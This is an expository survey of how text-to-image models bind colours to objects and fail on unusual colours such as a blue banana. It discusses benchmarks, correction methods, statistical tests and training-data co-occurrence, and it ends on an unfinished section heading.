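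The selection is uneven. Nearly half of the 35 colours are near-whites, greys or black, and many others are blues and turquoises. Plain red, yellow, green and blue are missing, probably because the web versions of these colours are more vivid than most real objects.

The 19 objects include chairs, hats, suitcases and balloons. The researchers also left out objects with little surface to measure, such as glasses. They kept crowns and guitars, although many crowns are gold and many guitars are brown.

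They paired each colour with three similar colours, between 5 and 30 apart in CIELAB, and three clearly different ones, more than 60 apart. Each colour pair has five prompts with randomly chosen objects, such as a sky-blue hat and a hot-pink pillow. Deleting the pillow and its colour gives the matching single-object prompt. Accuracy is the share of individual objects whose colour is close enough to the target. The lenient score in the last column also accepts the colour requested for the other object.

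| Model or method | One object | Two objects, similar colours | Two objects, different colours | Different colours, lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| FLUX | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Attend-and-Excite (on 1.4) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
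| Structured Diffusion (on 1.4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| SynGen (on 1.4) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Rich Text (on 1.5) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Bounded Attention (on 1.5) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1's score fell by 0.35 when it drew two objects in clearly different colours instead of one object. The lenient score recovers 0.24 of that, so leaks and swaps between the objects account for about two thirds of the fall. FLUX's score fell by only 0.07, from 0.56, and the lenient score recovers 0.02 of that.

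Most of FLUX's failures must have another cause, since it already missed the target colour on 44% of single objects. Many of these misses may be slightly wrong shades. In a user study, the benchmark's threshold accepted 64% of the colours that people accepted and rejected 69% of those they rejected. The differences in accuracy between conditions are therefore more informative than the accuracy in any one condition.

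The lenient score is most useful when the two colours are far apart. With similar colours, a slightly wrong shade can match the other object's colour by accident. This probably explains why FLUX's lenient score for similar colours was 0.66, higher than its ordinary score for a single object. With clearly different colours, the lenient score is more likely to underestimate leakage, because a blend of the two matches neither and leaks into the background aren't counted.

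CompColor provides strong evidence of a binding limit in Stable Diffusion. The single-object prompts contain the same objects and colour words, so a preference for gold crowns would lower both scores and couldn't explain the difference. A second object could also reduce accuracy by crowding the scene and making each object smaller, but that alone doesn't explain why the wrong colour was so often the one requested for the other object. These models would produce some yellow bananas beside yellow cars even if they had no association between bananas and yellow.

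The correction methods support this conclusion. SynGen changes generation so that each colour word's attention falls only on its own noun. It doubled the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on clearly different colours, from 0.28 to 0.56. The lenient score added only 0.01, so there were few leaks or swaps left. Since SynGen doesn't teach the model any new colours, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could evidently already draw many of the requested colours on these objects but was putting them on the wrong ones.

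Such corrections worsened results on single objects. SynGen reduced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.45, and all five methods increased the average colour distance. On clearly different colours, Rich Text and Bounded Attention did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model they modify.

Shomer Chai and colleagues also built an editor that recolours finished pictures. It first runs the prompt without its colour words to see where the model's attention places each object. It then steers each colour word to its object's region and pushes the object towards exact red, green and blue values. For clearly different colours, this raised accuracy by 24 points to 50% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 14 points to 63% on FLUX. MagicBrush, an editor that follows written instructions, raised accuracy by 20 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but lowered it by 2 on FLUX. The older InstructPix2Pix lowered it by 6 points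 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 29 on FLUX.

Better binding accounts for only part of the editor's gain. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, steering attention without the exact colour values added 10 points, and supplying the colour values without steering attention added 13. Supplying the exact colour can correct a wrong shade as well as a colour on the wrong object.

Training can reduce leakage too. The method in *Draw and Tell* trains image models to describe what they draw. Among the images rejected in its comparison, leaks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 13 in the control to 6 with the method, and those on FLUX.2 klein fell from 17 to 8.

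### Lower accuracy on fruit and animals

*GenColorBench* does include objects with typical colours, and it compares nine image models on five tasks. The simplest prompts name one object and one colour, such as "a red apple". Others put one coloured object in a scene, name two or three objects, each with its own colour, or require one object to match another's colour. The last task gives the colour as a numeric code. The table shows the percentage of correct colours.

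| Model | One colour name | One coloured object in a scene | Several coloured objects | Matching another object | Numeric code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 33.7 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 22.5 | 9.1 |
| Sana | 49.9 | 18.1 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 49.8 | 20.5 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 46.0 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| PixArt-Alpha | 49.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
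| PixArt-Sigma | 47.4 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 29.6 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 3.7 |
| OmniGen2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| BLIP3-o | 40.6 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 21.4 | 28.3 |

The low scores for several objects are weaker evidence of a severe binding problem than CompColor's, because a model could get them without ever confusing the objects. If a picture passes only when every colour is right, a model that independently succeeds on each object half the time will pass a quarter of the time with two objects and an eighth with three. Placing a single coloured object in a scene already reduces accuracy to 13–24%, which would lower the scores for several objects further.

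The comparison between kinds of object is more relevant to typical colours. On simple prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 56% on clothes and accessories, 53% on vehicles, 46% on animals and 30% on fruit and vegetables. All nine models scored lower on fruit and vegetables than on clothes, by 8 to 27 points, and eight of them scored lowest on fruit and vegetables. The results for animals are less consistent, as BLIP3-o scored lowest on animals but Sana scored higher on animals than on vehicles.

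*GenColorBench* also reports the main colours in 10,000 images from each model, which lean towards black, grey and brown in every category except fruit and vegetables. The paper connects this with the colour words in training captions and concludes that the models reproduce familiar combinations instead of separating an object from its colour. By its account, bananas stay yellow because the models have memorised the pairing. The paper calls the problem "a systemic bias in training data and architecture", where "systemic bias" means statistical regularities, not systemic bias in NIST's sense.

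The overall lean towards dull colours only weakly supports that conclusion, because it was measured without comparing the drawn colours with the requested ones. About a third of the benchmark's 267 most detailed colour names contain grey, black or brown. If the images came from the benchmark's own prompts, a model that followed them perfectly would also have produced many dull colours. Some objects in these categories also aren't usually black or brown. Testing the direction of the errors would require the table of requested and drawn colours for each object.

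### Separating the association from a lost colour word

Even a clear lean towards yellow bananas may occur because the model loses the colour word from the prompt and then draws the object in its usual colour.

Most of the 25-point gap in the worked example could arise without the association ever overriding a colour word. Suppose the model loses the colour word in 30% of its images, for reasons unrelated to bananas, and draws 95% of those bananas yellow. The blue-banana prompt would then fail in about 60 of 200 images. The yellow-banana prompt would fail in only 3, which is 5% of the 60 images that lost the word. These counts are close to the 60 and 10 failures in the table.

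Comparing the blue banana with the blue hat is more informative, because the model has to apply the same word to both. The hat failed 35 times. If 10% of hats are blue when the prompt names no colour, the model may have lost the word in as many as 35 / 0.9 ≈ 39 images, since about four of those hats would have been blue anyway. The banana failed 60 times, which is 21 more, or about 11 percentage points (interval roughly 2 to 19). About two thirds of the banana's failures would therefore be expected on a hat too, and only the remaining third needs an explanation specific to bananas.

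*GenColorBench* partly avoids the problem by requesting each kind of object in many colours. Suppose a benchmark requests N colours equally often, and a model that has lost the colour word draws colour c with probability d(c). Its chance of drawing the right colour by luck is

Σ (1/N) × d(c) = 1/N

because the probabilities d(c) add up to 1. A model that always draws bananas yellow is right only when the prompt asks for yellow. A model that draws shirts in many colours is right a little of the time for each colour, and the total is the same. With the benchmark's 29 broad colour names, both would be right about 3% of the time.

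With these 29 names, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 39% on fruit and vegetables and 64% on clothes and accessories. If it lost colour words equally often for all objects, the two scores would be about the same.

Part of the difference might come from how the software measures colour. The lists of parts it ignores include banana peel and sheep's wool but not the painted body of a car, so they could lower the scores for animals and fruit even if the pictures were correct. A tester should check whether the difference remains when people name the colours instead.

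If it does remain, the model may still be losing the colour word more often for bananas than for hats. One way to test this is to repair the colour information in the prompt. *NumColor* (Butt, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) did this for numeric colour codes, which text encoders split into fragments. For example, the code #FF5733 becomes "#", "FF", "57" and "33", and each fragment can draw attention to a different part of the picture.

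Butt and colleagues replaced the fragments with a single learned representation of the colour, without changing the text encoder or image network. Accuracy on numeric colours rose four- to ninefold across five models. The models could therefore draw many of these colours once the prompt conveyed them properly, so much of the original failure came from lost information.

A similar repair could strengthen the signal from the word "blue" equally for bananas and hats. If bananas then failed no more often than hats, weak colour information would be the more likely cause, although a stronger signal could also overcome a learned association. If the hats came out blue but the bananas stayed yellow, the association would be the better explanation.

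## Testing whether the model can produce the colour at all

A model that usually draws yellow bananas may still be able to draw a blue one. To find out, a tester can start with a plain prompt and move on to methods that interfere more with how the model works. The table lists eight steps for a model that drew a yellow banana when the prompt asked for a blue banana and another object.

| Step | If the banana comes out blue | If it stays yellow |
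|---|---|---|
| Ask for the blue banana alone | The model can draw one, and the second object probably caused the earlier failure | Confusion with the second object isn't the whole cause |
| Use many seeds | The ability exists but is unreliable | The success rate is below a limit set by the number of images |
| Reword the prompt | The earlier wording was part of the problem | Another wording may still work |
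| Describe the fruit without naming it | The word "banana" probably pulled the colour towards yellow | The description may bring up the same yellow bananas |
| Strengthen the guidance | The model had registered "blue", but too weakly | The colour word may be lost, or the ability may be missing |
| Change the prompt during denoising | The model can draw a blue banana if the early steps don't settle on yellow | The substitute prompt or the timing may be wrong |
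| Edit a finished picture | The editor can put blue on a banana that already exists | The editor may have misread the instruction |
| Change the internal representations | The network can draw it, but the prompt doesn't trigger the ability | The ability is probably missing, if the same change works on a book |

If any step repeatably produces a blue banana, the model can draw one. Failure at every step makes it more plausible that the model can't, but doesn't prove it, because a better method may exist. The tester should also try the same steps, with the same effort, on a neutral object such as a book. If blue books need only a plain prompt and blue bananas need a change of prompt during denoising, the model has the ability and the problem is specific to bananas. If neither comes out blue, the model probably can't render that blue on anything. Fine-tuning isn't on the list because it can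 teach a model something new.

### One banana, many seeds

Suppose the tester asks for "a photo of a blue banana" with 93 seeds and gets no blue bananas. The true success rate p may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce 93 failures in a row at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)⁹³ = 0.05

so p is about 3.2%. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 images. "The model never draws a blue banana" therefore means, after 93 attempts, that it does so less than about 3% of the time.

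A few successes can also be misleading. If 0.1% of a model's bananas are blue when the prompt names no colour, a tester who generates 3,000 images has a 95% chance of seeing at least one blue banana, even if the word "blue" has no effect. That image would show that the model can produce a blue banana, but not that it can do so on request. Running the same seeds with the prompt "a photo of a banana" shows whether the colour word makes a difference.

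### Rewording the prompt and replacing the name

How much rewording a prompt helps depends on which language model rewords it. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, had two language models rewrite its prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 and left the image model and the scoring unchanged. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while rewriting by PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference. A tester who had tried only PromptEnhancer-32B might have concluded that GPT-Image-2.5 had reached its limit. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, since parts of the benchmark require working something out before drawing it. A request for a blue banana requires little reasoning, so the gain could be much smaller.

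Replacing the object's name is a more specific test. If the word "banana" is causing the yellow, a prompt for "a long, curved fruit with a thick peel, coloured blue" might avoid it. The result counts only if raters who haven't seen the prompt recognise it as a banana, since the model may otherwise have drawn a different fruit.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, as part of a larger benchmark called CF-World. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer appears and is wrong on the day the farmer kills it. CF-World has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the candidates, and five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept those that at least two approved.

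Each scenario has three prompts. The first describes an ordinary scene, the second changes a law of the world and states the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to infer the result. In a colour version, the first might ask for a ripe banana on a table. The second would add that bananas turn blue as they ripen and that this one is blue, and the third would add only that bananas turn blue as they ripen.

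A vision-language model answers questions about each picture, and a weighted average of the answers gives a score from 0 to 1. These are the scores for seven of the 14 models, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge:

| Model | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
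| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The middle column is most relevant to unusual colours because its prompts state what the picture should show, as "a blue banana" does. All 14 models scored lower on them than on ordinary scenes. FLUX.2-dev fell from 0.83 to 0.48 and Nano Banana Pro from 0.93 to 0.76.

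The scoring may exaggerate the drop. If a model scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, its scores on the other two versions count as zero. Lei and colleagues also gave the judges different instructions for ordinary and changed scenes. They told a second judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, to search for flaws in the changed scenes but to be balanced about the ordinary ones, because it had given high scores to some pictures that kept their ordinary appearance. With that judge, Nano Banana Pro's score fell further, from 0.95 to 0.67. Gemini's instructions differed less, but it also agreed less with human raters on the middle prompts than on the ordinary ones (0.58 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

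Three further experiments on the ten open models investigated the cause. The first used 198 simple symbolic prompts about 33 rules, such as the direction of gravity. Scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 for the ordinary rules and from 0.07 to 0.53 for the altered ones. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 on the ordinary rules and 0.52 on the altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. A model that does equally badly on both has trouble drawing the effect of any rule, which is a capability limit rather than an attraction to the ordinary case.

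The second experiment dropped the rules and tested 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together. Scores fell from 0.92–0.99 on common pairs to 0.80–0.90 on rare ones. This small drop suggests that current open models can usually combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. A prompt for a blue banana is more like these prompts than like one for a world with different gravity. But the items and scoring differ from those of the main benchmark, so the two drops aren't directly comparable.

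The third experiment used descriptions instead of names for the relevant objects or attributes in the middle prompts. Every model's score improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.51 with the Qwen judge. Lei and colleagues conclude that the names "introduce measurable interference" but are not the main cause of the failures.

Some of these gains are too small to interpret. When the researchers repeated the original prompts with five seeds, the scores of SANA 1.5 and BAGEL-CoT had a standard deviation of 0.023, and each model gained 0.02 from the descriptions. The gain for FLUX.2-dev is much larger than its standard deviation of 0.014. Lei and colleagues also suggest that associations depend on particular words in diffusion models and lie deeper in unified models, which handle text and images in one network. But the average gains were 0.045 for the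 four diffusion models and 0.032 for the six unified models, and the unified model Show-o2 gained 0.06, more than three of the diffusion models did.

A small gain doesn't rule out a strong learned association either. Bananas are nearly always yellow in the training images, so a good description of one may produce the same colour as the name. CF-World is good evidence that models do worse when a prompt contradicts the ordinary world, but most of its items have nothing to do with colour, so it gives no estimate of how often models fail on a blue banana.

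### Stronger guidance and larger models

If the word "blue" influences a model but the usual yellow outweighs it, stronger guidance should produce more blue bananas. *ColorConceptBench* (Ruan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit for colours that a prompt only implies. Its 1,281 concepts are either plain objects, such as "apple", or objects with an adjective, such as "rotten apple" or "lonely cabin". A group of 168 professional designers coloured line drawings of these concepts, and the researchers kept 6,369 of the results. Seven open models generated images of each concept at seven guidance settings.

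The main measure is the earth mover's distance. It treats the colours in two sets of pictures as two piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Moving colour takes more work the more the shades differ. As guidance increased, the colours of OmniGen2, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 moved further from the designers' choices, while those of Stable Diffusion XL, Sana and Qwen-Image hardly changed.

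Larger models did no better. Stable Diffusion XL, with 2.6 billion parameters, was closer to the designers than the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image in four of six comparisons. But the models also differ in architecture and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

The benchmark also measured how much an adjective changed an object's colours. For visible states, such as "rotten", the models changed the colours on average about 78% as much as the designers did, and for emotional adjectives about 69% as much. OmniGen2, for example, gave a "cozy" cabin and a "lonely" cabin nearly the same colours. Ruan and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to keep the noun's usual colour, as when a mango stays yellow whatever its condition.

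These results don't show that guidance would fail for "a blue banana", because "rotten" doesn't name a colour. If a model has learned only a weak link between "rotten" and brown, guidance has little to amplify. High guidance can also oversaturate a picture, which would move it away from the designers' colours even if the hue were right. A direct test would compare "a blue banana" with "a blue book" at several guidance settings.

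### Changing the prompt during denoising

A method called R2F guides the model by switching between a rare prompt and a more common one during image generation. If the rare prompt asks for a hairy frog, the common prompt might name a hairy animal that is easier for the model to draw.

*Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explains why rare concepts need such help. At each step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the clean image as an average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Early on, the noise hides nearly everything, so common images dominate the average. For a banana, most of these would be yellow.

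Their method mixes the two prompts instead of switching between them. Let e_P be the model's noise estimate for the rare prompt, e_A its estimate for the anchor, and e_∅ its estimate for an empty prompt. In the guidance formula, the mixture (1 − γ)e_P + γe_A takes the place of e_P. At each step, the program chooses the γ that brings the guided estimate as close as possible to e_P:

γ = [(1 − w) / w] × [(e_P − e_∅) · (e_A − e_P)] / ‖e_A − e_P‖²

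The dot product measures how far two changes point in the same direction. When w = 1, there is no extra guidance, γ is zero and the anchor has no effect. The anchor therefore corrects a distortion that strong guidance introduces.

On RareBench, a set of prompts for rare concepts, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 61.5 with ordinary prompting, 75.7 with R2F and 84.1 with the adaptive mixture. In the unusual properties category, the scores were 49.4, 89.4 and 96.9. Neither method retrains the model, so the model could already draw many of the concepts that it missed with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o assigned the scores, which are based on a single seed and don't separate colour from other properties.

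Huberman and colleagues change the prompt in stages. GPT-4o finds the part of a prompt that conflicts with the image model's associations and writes up to three prompts that introduce that part gradually. For "Shrek is blue", the image model starts with "A blue ogre" and switches to the full prompt at step 3 of 50, once the main areas of colour are in place. In one of their examples, this produced a blue Shrek. The original prompt controlled nearly all of the process, so the model could draw a blue Shrek when the first steps had not already made him green.

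The researchers tested the method on Whoops-Hard, their set of 100 difficult prompts. GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the ratings by 20. With the method, the average for FLUX rose from 44.3 to 62.13, or from about 2.2 to 3.1 on the original scale. Only a few of the prompts, such as sunflowers with pink petals and a black playground, concern colour.

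Many failures remained. The researchers attributed 63.3% of those they analysed to an unsuitable substitute prompt, 33.3% to limits of the image model, such as its difficulty with an empty swimming pool, and 3.3% to bad timing. In many of the cases with an unsuitable prompt, writing a better one by hand solved the problem.

A method can also help one model and harm another. Huberman and colleagues tried R2F on the same 100 prompts, and it raised Stable Diffusion 3's score slightly, from 55.73 to 57.06. Their own version of R2F for FLUX lowered that model's score from 44.3 to 32.80. If a prompt for a blue banana still produces a yellow one at this step, the tester should check that the method helps with other unusual prompts on the same model before concluding that the model can't produce the colour.

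### Editing a finished picture

Recolouring a picture of a banana is easier than drawing a blue one from scratch, because the shape, peel and lighting are already there. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, report a success rate for a similar task, making pictures of animals in the wrong colour to test models that answer questions about images. They had Gemini generate pictures of frogs, tigers, capybaras, ravens, flamingos and scarlet ibises, then change each animal's colour. Two people checked the results without knowing the intended colour, and a picture passed only if both named that colour and found the quality acceptable.

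When Gemini had to recolour an animal, 120 of 135 pictures passed (88.9%). When it had to change the number of legs instead, only 110 of 302 passed (36.4%). Both tasks call for an animal with an unusual feature, so the difference suggests that Gemini can produce an unusual colour much more easily than an unusual number of legs. However, a clear number of legs may be harder to draw and to check in any picture, even when the number is normal. The result doesn't show how often Gemini would draw a green flamingo from a text prompt alone.

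Some editing tools, such as the one by Shomer Chai and colleagues, supply the exact colour themselves. Success with such a tool is weaker evidence about the image model, because the model doesn't have to match the word "blue" to a colour.

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues addresses the same problem in models that read images rather than generate them. A model that labels a pink frog green may be unable to detect the colour, or it may rely on learned associations between frogs and green. The researchers gave the model other examples with correct answers before asking the question. With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B on wrongly coloured animals rose from 70.0% to 96.7%, while its accuracy on normally coloured ones fell from 91.7% to 87.9%. It could also name the colours of plain shapes without any examples. The model could therefore already detect the colours, but its learned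 associations about the animals had interfered with its answers.

Examples did not reliably help the model count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task with no usual answer to mislead it. The examples brought out an ability the model already had but did not make up for a weak one. A tester could adapt this method to an image model that accepts reference pictures by giving it a picture of a red cucumber and one of a purple carrot, then asking for a blue banana. The references shouldn't include a blue banana, because the model could copy it.

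### Changing the internal representations

The experiments by Park and colleagues with small coloured circles show when a hidden ability appears during training. The researchers saved copies of their models throughout training and tried to get small blue circles, the combination missing from the training data, from each copy in three ways:

- They gave the model the ordinary input for a small blue circle.
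- They exaggerated the colour in the input, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue.
- They added the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal representation of the request.

With the ordinary input, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, which is also about when stronger guidance began to help. Before then, none of the methods worked, so the early models had a capability limit.

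Another experiment showed why the later failures occurred. The researchers took the part of the finished model that converts the input into an internal representation and put it into earlier copies of the model. In runs where the finished model responded to the ordinary input, the altered copies also began to draw small blue circles at about 6,000 steps. Between 6,000 and 8,000 steps, therefore, the unaltered models already had the ability to draw these circles, but the ordinary input did not yet trigger it.

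Park and colleagues then created an association between a shape and a colour on purpose. Their motivating example was the strawberry. Captions rarely describe strawberries as red because readers take the colour for granted, and a large image model drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". They trained small models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but deleted the word "red" from some of the captions for red triangles. When they asked for a blue triangle, the model trained with every caption intact drew a blue one. As they deleted the word from more captions, the triangle turned purple and finally red.

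When the word was missing from half of the captions, exaggerating the colour in the input produced blue triangles every time after about 1,000 training steps. With the ordinary input, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps. These models could already draw blue triangles, but a learned association between triangles and red hid that ability. A red triangle drawn in response to "blue triangle" was therefore evidence of bias, in the sense of a learned association, rather than inability.

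The finding partly extends to photographs. A model trained on celebrity portraits never learned to produce women with hats from the ordinary input in two million training steps, but changing its internal representations made it produce them. Park and colleagues caution that they tested simple concepts on mostly synthetic data, and that real concepts often depend on one another.

Later work suggests the same. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) extracts separate concepts from a trained diffusion model and uses them to guide it, without retraining, towards combinations missing from its training data. The method can only recombine concepts the model has already learned. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), which cites Park and colleagues, emphasises that continuous training objectives influence whether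 a model learns to recombine concepts.

In a large model, the tester should check that the intervention changes only the banana. When *DifFRACT* amplified a model's features for red, the surroundings turned red more often than the target object did. If the whole picture turns blue, a blue banana shows only that the intervention tinted the image. A random change of the same strength is a useful control, because any large disturbance might stop the model from drawing its usual yellow banana.

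### Unusual colours in the models of late 2026

Most recent tests of leading image models mix colour with other requirements, so the evidence on unusual colours is indirect. It suggests that a plain request for a blue object is now fairly easy for them. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compared models on 48 prompts. The most common failures it lists for Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro, include miscounts, wrong spatial relations, garbled text and distorted shapes, but not colour errors. However, the prompts weren't chosen to contradict usual colours.

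Image models still do poorly on harder counterfactual requests. On the counterfactual prompts in *GenOlympiad*, Nano Banana Pro had a strict score of 27.8, the best of the commercial image models, while the original Nano Banana scored 5.9. The benchmark is designed to find the limits of the best models, so a model that scores low on it may still be able to produce a simple blue banana.

Exact shades are a separate weakness. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) used *GenColorBench* to test image models on colours given as numeric codes. The unmodified models in its full test were right less than 8% of the time. ColorTuning, which controls colour in the latent code, raised the accuracy of FLUX to 81.20% on the web colours. NumColor reached 47–52%. Both results support the earlier conclusion that models can draw many exact colours that they rarely produce when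 prompted with a numeric code.

A newer model may draw blue bananas without difficulty only because it responds more strongly to the word "blue", so its success doesn't show that the older model was merely less capable and not biased. In the earlier invented example, a prompt that favoured blue by 100 to 1 gave about 9% blue bananas without extra guidance. If better training raised that ratio to 10,000 to 1, the share would be about 91%, even with the association between bananas and yellow unchanged.

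In pictures of people, a model that follows prompts more reliably can still have more stereotyped defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) scored how stereotyped models' pictures were, from 0 to 5, when the prompt left a characteristic open, and measured how often the pictures matched the prompt. GPT Image 2 matched 99.6% of prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 matched 77.9%, but GPT Image 2's defaults were more stereotyped, at 3.49 against 3.22.

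Models might even form stronger associations as they improve. Lei and colleagues suggest that a model with better knowledge of the ordinary world may be less able to depart from it. Over five seeds, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes (0.837 against 0.815) but lower on changed scenes with the result stated (0.338 against 0.425). However, the commercial models in the same benchmark scored highest on both, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

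To learn whether an association has weakened, a tester should give the older and newer versions of the model the prompt "a photo of a banana" and compare the share of yellow bananas. The tester should also compare how often each version fails to produce blue bananas and blue books. If blue books improve as much as blue bananas, the newer version has probably become better at following colour words in general. If blue bananas improve much more, either the association has weakened or the model has become better at overriding it, and the results from the prompt without a colour word help to tell which.

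## Tracing the failure to training data

In an example from *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards in various colours but had trouble recolouring a panda, and changed the background or the lighting instead. The researchers thought the model had probably not seen pandas in other colours during training.

It is reasonable to guess that the failure comes from the training data, but the guess was made without counting the pandas in that data. To support it, researchers would need to show that the model fails more often on object-colour combinations that are rare in its training data. A stronger test would be to change how often a combination occurs, retrain the model and see whether the failures change too.

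A failure that comes from training data may still reflect a capability limit rather than a learned association, for instance if few captions describe two objects. If the cause is a learned association, the errors should be concentrated in particular pairs of object and colour. The more yellow bananas outnumber blue ones in the training data, the more often a request for a blue banana should produce a yellow one, while requests for mugs should be unaffected.

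### Counting colours in captions

*GenColorBench* counts colour words in the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B and the main source of training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Neutral colours are overrepresented in the captions, which matches the models' tendency towards black, grey and brown. Accuracy also seems to rise with frequency. The models did 8–20% better on basic colours such as red and blue than on intermediate ones such as bluish green. Numeric colour codes are rare in the captions, and most models usually got them wrong.

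This match is weaker evidence than it seems. Many shoes, cars and chairs really are black, grey or brown, so a model could learn these colours from the training images even if no caption named them. The gains from NumColor also showed that rarity isn't the only problem with numeric codes, and not all nine models learned from LAION-2B.

More importantly, the counts cover colour words alone, not combinations of colour and object. If overall frequency decided the colour, bananas would also tend to come out black or grey. Fruit and vegetables are the only category without that tendency, so what the models learned about colour must depend on the object. The paper's explanation that models memorised the link between bananas and yellow is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of how often the two appear together.

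*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) provides broader evidence on single concepts. It compared how often concepts appear in training data with performance on classification, retrieval and image generation, using about twenty text-to-image models for generation. It found that steady improvement requires exponentially more examples. If ten times as many pictures of a concept add 10 points to a score, the next 10 points require another tenfold increase. This could explain failures on a rare colour word such as "zaffre". But "banana" and "blue" are both common, so for a blue banana the frequency of the combination matters instead.

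### From single words to pairs

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measure combinations with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose a collection has 400 million captions, with "banana" in 200,000, "yellow" in 4 million and "blue" in 6 million. If the words occurred independently, "banana" would appear with "yellow" in about 2,000 captions and with "blue" in about 3,000. If the actual counts are 10,000 and 600, the PMI is log 5 ≈ 1.6 for yellow and log 0.2 ≈ −1.6 for blue.

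Qu and Xie counted pairs among 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M, a smaller collection. They generated 200,000 pictures that each combined an object with a second concept, and had CLIP name the object. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but a correlation that high must describe averages over many pictures, so the 14-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

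A second experiment used real photographs with a small picture of another object pasted in. Accuracy was about 10 points lower when the pasted objects were those least expected to appear with the main object than when they were the most expected. This is closer to a causal test because the main object stays the same, but the experiment changes the test pictures, not the training data.

Both experiments tested recognition, and the results may not carry over to image generation. Qu and Xie made their pictures with FLUX.1-dev and found them realistic even for rare pairs. A colour study could still use their formula, but it should count "blue" only where the word describes the banana, because a caption about a banana on a blue plate also contains both words.

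Familiar pairs can also make a binding test too easy. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* reports that in one existing test, 79.8% of the correct captions overlapped with object-attribute pairings found in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the captions with swapped attributes. A model could therefore often pick the right caption by preferring the more familiar one. On a synthetic test that separated seen from unseen pairings, all nine versions of CLIP lost accuracy as the share of unseen pairings rose. A tester who swaps the colours of a banana and a car should therefore count how often each colour appears in the training data with the car as well as with the banana.

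### What captions leave out

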